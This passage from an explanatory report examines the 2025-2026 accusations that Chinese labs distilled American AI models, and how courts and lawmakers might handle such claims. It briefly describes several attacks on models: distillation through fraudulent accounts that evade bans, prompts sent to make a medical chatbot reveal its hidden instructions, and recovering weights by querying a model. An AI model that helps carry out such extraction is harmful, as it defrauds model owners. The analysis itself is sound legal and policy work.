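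| American model in the advisory's DeepSeek list | Public release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
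| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not OpenAI product names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini by the first and GPT-4.1 nano by the second. OpenAI released the two GPT-4.1 models in April 2025, also after R1 came out.

At least eight of the 12 models therefore came out after the original R1. The agencies might have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May 2025. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the May update. But GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were not released until after the stated period, so later versions can explain their inclusion only if the period is also wrong.

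The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The advisory lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models MiniMax distilled to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. The agencies may have meant M2.1, which followed in December. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Training on its outputs would not require fraudulent accounts or access to OpenAI's servers.

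Readers cannot check the unpublished evidence behind the advisory's conclusions, so these errors in the parts they can check are a reason to be cautious about the rest. The errors do not show that the companies are innocent, and they could have come from someone combining records about several versions of a model into one list.

### From logs to training data

An owner's logs normally end when the answer reaches the customer, so they don't show whether the customer trained a model on it. But Anthropic's September report says that the companies also used Claude for the later steps. According to the report, SenseTime had Claude write the software that prepared its training data, then used Claude to start and monitor training runs. Zhipu had Claude clean up the reasoning it had collected, and Xiaomi had Claude turn users' conversations into cleaner training examples.

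If this is correct, Anthropic's logs may contain some of the rivals' own code and details of their training runs. That would be strong evidence that Claude's answers entered training, of a kind a model's owner would rarely have. For now, readers have only Anthropic's description, but an independent examiner could check the logs without Anthropic making them public.

The report also makes stronger claims about some companies than others. It states that Alibaba used the collected reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but only that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training process. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic infers the reseller's purpose partly from its selling access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but not to Chinese ones, though a company could also run such a business to make money.

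Some independent evidence fits Anthropic's account. Desai and colleagues' detectors found some of Claude's habits in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, though a permitted intermediary or text from the web could also explain this. The detectors attributed most of Qwen3.8 Max's texts to GPT, although Anthropic accuses Alibaba of the largest campaign against Claude. That result and the accusation can both be right, because training on Claude's reasoning about software need not change how a model writes stories, and Qwen3.8 is not among the versions Anthropic names.

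Because K3's weights are public, Anthropic could also test whether K3 predicts the answers Anthropic sent to accounts allegedly belonging to Moonshot much better than similar answers sent to other customers. Anthropic's report does not include this test.

An outside check would be valuable because everyone who has spoken about the logs has an interest in the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. The US government is trying to preserve an American lead, and the Chinese ministry is defending its country's companies.

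### How much the answers contributed

The exchange totals don't count training examples, so they are a poor measure of how much a model learned. Anthropic attributes more than three million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, but says Zhipu used most of them to clean reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude partly to serve their customers, and Alibaba also used it as a research assistant.

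Even a count of training examples would need to be compared with the size of the training set. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would be a negligible addition to the trillions of tokens used in the first stage of training a large model, but they would make up almost a fifth of a fine-tuning set as large as R1's. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

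The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report, however, says that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. Adding those costs would raise the figure but would not show how much DeepSeek had saved by distilling other models.

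For K3, thezvi considers distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story" but nowhere near all of it. He notes that an early, unofficial estimate puts K3 on the trend for Chinese models, and that its large size could explain much of its performance. Moonshot credits a new architecture that it says gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. But K3 could follow the trend and still depend heavily on distillation if the earlier Chinese models did too.

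The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven abilities could be a sign of distillation. K3 scored close to Fable on popular benchmarks, but a British test found its hacking skills far behind those of the leading models, and its mathematics was also weaker. A distilled model could show this pattern if it had copied only some of its teacher's abilities, but so could an independent model whose developer had concentrated on popular benchmarks.

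Training the model twice, with and without the disputed answers, and comparing the results would measure their contribution better. Only the developer has the data to do this, and for a model as large as K3, repeating even the final stage of training would be expensive. Outsiders can instead look at what happens when the supply of answers shrinks. On 26 November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

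This suggests that Z.AI had been relying on American models to some extent, but the evidence is one anonymous source's account of one delay. Z.AI still released another model, GLM-5.4, that week. Releases also depend on computing power. According to the same report, Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing. Since distillation also requires computing power, a slowdown after the new American chip restrictions of 19 November would not show how much Moonshot had depended on Claude's answers.

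## 2020 to 2026: what courts and legislatures require

An owner that goes to court has to choose a legal ground, and each ground requires it to prove different facts.

| Ground | What the owner must prove | Technical evidence that helps | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The rival accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | Account records; traces of the owner's answers in the suspect model | The rival never agreed, or the clause is unenforceable |
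| Trade secrets | The information was valuable and protected, and the rival obtained it by improper means | Weight comparisons; records of who had access | Reverse engineering or independent development |
| Copyright | The owner holds copyright in what the rival copied | Weight comparisons; passages the suspect model repeats word for word | No human author, or fair use |
| Computer misuse | The rival entered a computer system without authorisation | Account and network records | The service was open to customers |
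| Unfair competition (China) | The rival exploited the owner's investment in breach of business ethics and harmed the owner | Comparisons of weights, structure and outputs | Independent development |

OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2026 accusations in memos, reports and press statements, where they did not have to show their logs to the accused companies. Most of the American cases below concern insurance quotes, song lyrics or personal profiles, and apply to distillation only by analogy.

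### Contract

OpenAI's terms of use give customers ownership of the answers they receive but forbid using them to develop competing models. Anthropic and Google have similar clauses.

To prove a breach of such a clause, the owner needs evidence of what the rival did with the answers, which account records rarely show. The rival's use of false names to open accounts is easier to prove, because the owner's own records can establish it. LinkedIn succeeded with this kind of claim in 2022, when a federal judge in California found that the company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and through contractors who used fake accounts. hiQ then agreed to a judgment of $500,000.

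A rival that bought the model's answers from a reseller may never have accepted the owner's terms. The owner can sue the reseller for breach, or try to prove that the rival knowingly induced the breach. Either claim requires records from the reseller.

American courts also disagree about how far terms of service can restrict copying. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, suspected Google of taking its transcriptions. It watermarked them with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, then found the pattern in Google's search results. Genius sued for breach of its terms, but in 2022 a federal appeals court held that this was really a copyright claim. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so its suit failed even though the watermark was good evidence of copying.

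An AI company would have to distinguish its case from that one, perhaps by arguing that its clause restricts what customers build, which copyright law does not cover. A different appeals court accepted a related argument in 1996, when it enforced a licence that limited commercial use of a telephone directory on disc. The rival could also argue that the clause restrains competition. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that judges must weigh such a restraint between businesses by its overall effect on competition, so a court could uphold the clause or void it.

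Even a successful claim may bring in little money. The owner has to show what the breach cost it, and a customer who switches to a cheaper model may have many reasons.

### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A rival breaks the law by acquiring this information through improper means, such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation. The act expressly allows reverse engineering (working out how a product works by studying it) and independent development.

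Private weights fit this definition well. If an employee leaves with them and a rival's model matches, a weight comparison and the employee's access records may be enough evidence. Published weights are no longer secret, so the owner has to rely on the licence or another ground to stop someone using them.

Distillation is harder to fit into trade secret law, because the owner sells the model's answers to any customer. Huxiu's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), a Chinese article on the American debate, notes that outputs are not usually trade secrets and that a link between particular outputs and a rival model's abilities is hard to prove.

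The most helpful precedent for an owner is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife kept a private database of life insurance prices and let anyone request individual quotes from it online. Its rivals hired someone whose program requested every possible quote for two postal areas and collected more than 43 million in four days.

In 2020, the federal appeals court for the 11th Circuit rejected a judge's ruling that taking the quotes could not be misappropriation because each one was public. It held that the whole database could be secret even if individual quotes were not, and that using a program to collect more quotes than is humanly possible might count as improper means. The court sent the case back, and in 2024 it upheld a finding that the rivals had misappropriated the secret.

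An owner can argue by analogy that a million answers reveal something about its model that one answer does not, though the analogy is imperfect because the quotes were pieces of Compulife's database and a chatbot's answers are not pieces of its weights. The argument would be stronger against someone who recovered weights from queries, as Carlini and colleagues did with the final layers of two OpenAI models. Companies that sell access to models expect customers to query them with programs, so automation alone is unlikely to count as improper means. Using false identities would be better evidence of improper means, because the act's list of them includes misrepresentation.

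OpenEvidence, whose AI service answers doctors' medical questions, made a claim of this kind in February 2025. It alleged that an executive of a rival company, Pathway Medical, had used a doctor's credentials to get access and then sent prompts designed to make the service reveal its hidden instructions. Those instructions are easier to describe as a secret than ordinary answers. But a defendant can argue that questioning a product is reverse engineering, and that instructions a chatbot will repeat on request are poorly protected.

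Chinese courts have accepted that a secret can consist largely of known parts. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026) discusses a Shenzhen case about a recommendation algorithm and concludes that an algorithm using existing models can be a trade secret. In that case, the rival's development team included people who had also worked for the algorithm's owner. In a case about a laboratory process, China's Supreme People's Court held that collecting scattered facts from different publications does not show that a complete, tested method was public. The same reasoning could protect a company's training method even if each technique has appeared in a paper.

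The Supreme People's Court has also relied on a rival's failure to explain a resemblance. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* describes a dispute over software and data for designing industrial compressors. The owner showed how codes in the rival's product documents corresponded to its own secret data, and reproduced the documents' performance figures. The rival could not reasonably explain the matching codes. The evidence also included its admission of an earlier misappropriation. The court ordered the two companies and their founders to pay about 166 million yuan.

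### Copyright

A model owner that relies on copyright must first show that it holds a copyright. US copyright law protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, concludes that training on a model's answers does not infringe copyright if the answers are not copyrighted. Karim adds that copyright does not protect ideas or methods of operation, so a rival may be free to imitate how a model behaves. OpenAI assigns its customers its rights in the answers they receive, so any copyright in those answers would probably belong to the customers.

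Weights have a similar problem because people write the training program, but the program sets the numbers. An essay in *人工智能3.0* (2025), a collection from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, explains this with the equation y = ax + b. In ordinary software, a programmer chooses a and b, whereas in a trained model, people choose the form of the equation and supply examples of x and y, and training finds a and b. The essay therefore considers the case for copyright stronger for a model's structure than for its weights.

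Copyright protection for model weights could differ by country. Under the UK's 1988 copyright act, if a computer generates a work without a human author, whoever made the necessary arrangements counts as the author. It is unclear whether this rule covers weights, because they are not obviously literary or artistic works.

Courts have also considered whether a model can be a copy of the works used to train it. In November 2025, two European courts reached different results within a week. The High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge held that the model's weights neither stored nor reproduced the images. A Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, because OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs almost word for word in response to simple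 prompts. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies in the weights.

Much of the difference comes from the evidence. GEMA could show that the models output particular lyrics. An owner could run a similar test on a surrogate by giving it the beginning of the owner's answers and checking whether it continues them word for word. This would help only if the repeated text were protected by copyright, for instance because people at the owner's company had written it. The test would not detect a surrogate that learned to reason like the owner's model without repeating its text.

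Copyright can apply when people wrote the training material, as an American case shows. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool partly on material derived from summaries of court rulings written by editors at its competitor, Thomson Reuters. In February 2025, a federal judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of these summaries and rejected its fair-use defence, partly because Ross was building a competing product. Ross appealed.

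### Computer misuse

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access granted. The owner doesn't need to show that anyone trained a model, so account and network records are the main evidence. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that someone allowed to see information does not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who secretly distils a model therefore has a reasonable defence.

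The defence is weaker for someone the owner has already shut out. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. Laboratories that replace banned accounts with new ones under false names are in a similar position. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, unauthorised-access charges may fit such campaigns better than trade-secret charges, but the US would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

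### Douyin's case against Yiruike

*科技法治典型案例集*, a Beijing casebook by 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室, describes what it calls China's first final judgment protecting an AI model's structure and parameters. The case began with an effect that Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, released on 15 June 2020 to redraw users' photos and videos as comic characters. Seven weeks later, Yiruike released a similar effect in its B612 app. Douyin sued for more than five million yuan.

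Douyin hired artists to draw comic versions of over 50,000 photographs. It then adapted CycleGAN, a published design for converting images from one style to another, and trained it on the pairs of photographs and drawings. During training, Douyin kept adjusting the model, and artists corrected faults in the drawings by hand.

The court found that the two effects gave the characters a similar style and facial details, and made similar mistakes. Effects from other companies turned the same photographs into clearly different pictures, so they served as a simple set of reference models. With help from technical experts, the court also found that the models closely matched in structure, the data in their convolutional layers (the layers that detect visual patterns), resolution and activation functions. According to an expert opinion, the models were essentially the same apart from details that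 hardly affected the pictures, and the two companies were unlikely to have designed such similar models independently.

Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. Two developers who start from CycleGAN can easily end up with similar structures and the same activation functions. Matching data in the convolutional layers, if that means matching learned weights, is much harder to explain without copying, because separate training runs normally produce unrelated weights. The published accounts include neither a similarity score nor a measure of how closely independently trained versions of CycleGAN would match, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate of false accusations.

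Zhong Lun reports that, according to the expert opinion, a technician could extract the model from Douyin's app and decrypt it, so Yiruike had the opportunity to copy it. The court then required Yiruike to prove its claim of independent development. Yiruike said that another company had developed the effect for it, but could not produce valid records of the design work, training data or adjustments. On appeal, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found it highly probable that Yiruike had directly used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model, and held that Yiruike should bear the consequences of failing to provide evidence.

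Douyin's evidence of access and close similarity was enough to require Yiruike to explain where its model came from, so Douyin did not have to find that out itself. A developer with ordinary training records could have given that explanation. The burden would be less fair if a court imposed it for similar outputs alone, since independently developed models can also produce similar outputs.

Douyin had also claimed copyright in the comic pictures, though not in the model's weights. The first court rejected the claim, holding that gathering drawings and training a model prepared material and made a tool rather than creating a work, and that the effect left little room for personal expression. Neither side appealed on this point. The appeal court did not decide whether copyright law can protect AI models, despite the headline of China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, which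 states that it cannot.

Douyin did not plead trade secrets, and Zhong Lun thinks this was wise. There was no evidence that an employee had leaked the model, so the most likely explanation was that someone had extracted it from the app. Yiruike could have called that reverse engineering, which is a defence in Chinese trade-secret law too.

The courts instead applied Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general rule that businesses must act in good faith and follow business ethics. They could use it because no specific intellectual-property right or more specific prohibition covered the conduct. The appeal court found that the two companies competed directly, that Douyin's investment in the model had given it a legitimate advantage, and that Yiruike had avoided the same cost by taking the result. It also recognised an ethical rule for the industry that companies should not,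 without permission, directly use structures and parameters that others have improved through training.

Yiruike objected that Douyin had trained its model on illegally obtained photographs. The first court considered this irrelevant, and the appeal court said Yiruike had not shown that the photographs were directly connected to the choice and use of the model's structure and parameters. On 31 March 2025, the appeal court upheld an award of 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs.

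The ruling concerns a model that one company took from another, so it does not settle whether distillation is unfair competition. In a closer case from the Beijing casebook, a company copied more than 50,000 short videos and their comments from a rival's app and showed them in its own. The courts awarded five million yuan because the company had taken the results of its rival's investment without paying comparable costs. Distillation differs in that the surrogate produces new answers instead of displaying copied material. A revision of the law that took effect in October 2025 also prohibits using fraud or evading technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. An owner could cite this against a rival that used fake accounts, if a court accepts that a model's answers are the owner's data.

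The same law can protect published material. In another Beijing case, a company had put 200 hours of recorded speech online under an open licence. The courts held that the recordings were no longer secret, but that a rival had competed unfairly by using them without following the licence. They awarded 100,000 yuan plus costs. The owner of a published model could make a similar argument against a rival that ignores the model's licence.

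The casebook also warns judges against applying Article 2 too broadly. It advises them to treat a resemblance as lawful if it comes from public research, a lawful improvement or a substantially different function.

### Obtaining the weights and records

In the United States, a lawsuit can give the owner evidence that it could not get by querying the suspect model. Once the case proceeds, either side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, including weights, checkpoints, training data and logs. Either side can also subpoena cloud providers, payment companies and resellers. The judge can refuse demands that are out of proportion to the case.

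The owner's complaint must state facts that make copying plausible, or a judge can dismiss it before the suspect has disclosed anything. Query tests are useful at this stage even if they are too unreliable to decide the case. A clear test result, together with account records that point to the same rival, would give the judge a reason to let the case continue.

Trade secrets do not exempt a company from disclosure, but the judge can limit who sees them. Often, only outside lawyers and independent experts may examine the material, on a computer that is not connected to the internet. An expert could use such a computer to run the agreed tests on both models' weights without either company seeing the other's. An expert could also check whether answers from the owner's model appear in the suspect's training data.

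Courts can also order companies to disclose account records on a large scale. In the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. An AI company that sued over distillation would have to expect similar demands. The defendant would want to check how the plaintiff had linked the accounts to it, and might ask how the plaintiff had obtained its own training data. These demands may discourage some model owners from suing.

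If a party intentionally destroys electronic evidence it should have kept, an American judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable. The owner should therefore demand early that the suspect keep its checkpoints and logs, which developers might otherwise delete to save space.

Chinese courts do not have such a broad process, but they can order a party to produce particular evidence and hold a refusal against that party. In the short-video case, the judges took into account the defendant's refusal to hand over its viewing and revenue figures. Under China's trade-secret rules, an owner can also shift the burden of proof to the suspect by presenting evidence of access and substantial similarity.

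Evidence is harder to get when the two companies are in different countries. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. An American judge can still order a Chinese developer to produce its training data and penalise it for refusing, but the penalty may have little effect if the developer has no money or business in the United States. If the developer has published its model's weights, the owner of the allegedly copied model can compare the two models without anyone's cooperation.

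### How a court would assess a statistical test

American judges decide whether a jury may hear expert evidence. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* ruling in 1993, they have considered whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use and whether specialists generally accept it. Under a rule clarified in 2023, the side presenting the expert must show that, more likely than not, the method is reliable and the expert applied it properly.

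The error rate is likely to cause the most argument. If an accuser quotes a very low rate based on unsuitable reference models, the other side's expert could point to the two independent Pythia models that a similarity test wrongly linked. Zhu and colleagues' shuffling test and the test based on training order are easier to defend, because their p-values follow from the accuser's random choices. The accuser would still have to prove that it made those choices as it claims.

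If an owner chose its own test inputs, its expert should also run them on independent models that the owner has not seen, to answer the charge that the owner rigged the inputs.

The judge or jury must then decide whether the evidence as a whole meets the standard of proof. In an American civil case, the accuser must show that copying is more likely than not. *Stemma*'s query test caught 87.8% of related pairs of models while flagging 1% of unrelated ones. The table gives the chance that a flagged model is a copy under different assumptions about the other evidence and the false-flag rate.

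| Chance of copying before the test | If the test flags 1% of comparable independent models | If it flags 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the owner tested the whole market) | 64% | 15% |
| 50% (account records already point to the rival) | 99% | 90% |

An accuser with no other evidence could meet the civil standard only if the lower false-flag rate applied to models like the suspect's. With good account records, the accuser would meet it at either rate. Courts would not normally calculate a probability like this, and judges are often reluctant to find someone liable on statistics alone. In a criminal case, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, even a 90% probability would be too low.

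### Bills, sanctions and export controls

Hansen wrote in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (November 2026) that distillation was not explicitly illegal under American law. The main proposal to change the government's response is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a meeting on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Huxiu's summary says that the House passed it, but the article itself mentions only the committee vote. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

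The bill would have the government identify, publicly name and punish foreign organisations that extract the abilities of American models without permission. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add each one to the Commerce Department's Entity List, and American companies would need a licence to export controlled goods or technology to any organisation added. The bill would not settle what a model's owner has to prove in a lawsuit against a competitor.

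Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants it changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. The bill's definition matters because researchers also send models many automated questions, for instance to compare their abilities or look for security flaws. Huxiu warns that broad rules on distillation or automated testing could restrict ordinary research and put American developers at a disadvantage if foreign ones remained free to distil.

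A second bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced on 23 July, would let AI companies and security researchers share more information about distillation and other threats (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Distillers spread their requests over many accounts and sometimes several services, so companies that compared records might find links that none could see alone. The shared records could also help a model's owner show who controlled an account.

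The US government can add a company to the Entity List without a new law. According to Just Security, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company acts against American security or foreign-policy interests. That is a much lower standard than a court would apply, and officials can rely on evidence the public never sees. The government listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, not for distillation. Hansen was still calling for listings over distillation in mid-November 2026.

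Just Security recommends first listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then restricting their use of American cloud computing, and cutting them off from the American financial system only if they continue. It acknowledges that listed companies can form new subsidiaries or rent computing power through intermediaries. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. A separate 2022 law allows sanctions for stealing trade secrets, but the government would first have to argue that a model's answers can be trade secrets, and that argument is as uncertain here as in a lawsuit.

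### Whether distillation is theft

Those who call distillation theft point to the cost it avoids and the deception it can involve. American laboratories spend billions of dollars on training and hope to recover the money by selling access. Just Security argues that if a rival can use their models' answers to build a similar model and give it away, the laboratories end up subsidising their competitors. In the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, the rivals used false identities and evaded restrictions, which suggests they knew the owners would have refused.

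Karim doubts that the word fits, because the owner still has its weights and code and the rival has never seen them. Karim compares distillation to a student attending a professor's public lectures and later building a course from the notes. The law normally allows people to study a competitor's product and make something similar, which is why trade-secret law permits reverse engineering. If AI companies could also stop customers from learning from answers the customers own, the companies with the best models could make it harder for anyone to catch up.

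The lecture comparison works better for a customer that pays under its own name than for one that opens thousands of fake accounts. If a student used a forged card to get into a private lecture, people would usually call it fraud. Fraud, breach of contract and learning from the answers are separate acts, so a model's owner can have a strong complaint about the first two even if the third is lawful. The owner's account records are also better evidence of the first two.

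Critics also call American developers inconsistent for training their own models on other people's work without permission. After Anthropic's accusations in February 2026, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge in that case ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and compared it to teaching people to write. A company that trained its model on Claude's outputs could make much the same argument.

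Just Security replies that the two kinds of conduct are not equivalent. Scraping the web did not involve tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and authors can sue American developers in American courts, whereas Chinese laboratories are largely beyond those courts' reach. It also argues that the government has a security interest in keeping these abilities from China's military, whatever the developers have done. That interest may justify export controls, but it does not show that distillation is theft, since it would exist even if the Chinese laboratories had paid for every answer and broken no terms.

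A developer could reconcile the two positions by arguing that a chatbot does not replace the books it learned from, while a distilled model competes directly with its teacher. The ruling against Ross gives this distinction some support. But many writers and publishers say that chatbots do compete with them, and where they are right, the same principle applies to the developer. A complaint based on fake accounts and broken terms is more consistent, though the developer then has to answer for any websites whose terms it ignored when collecting its own data.
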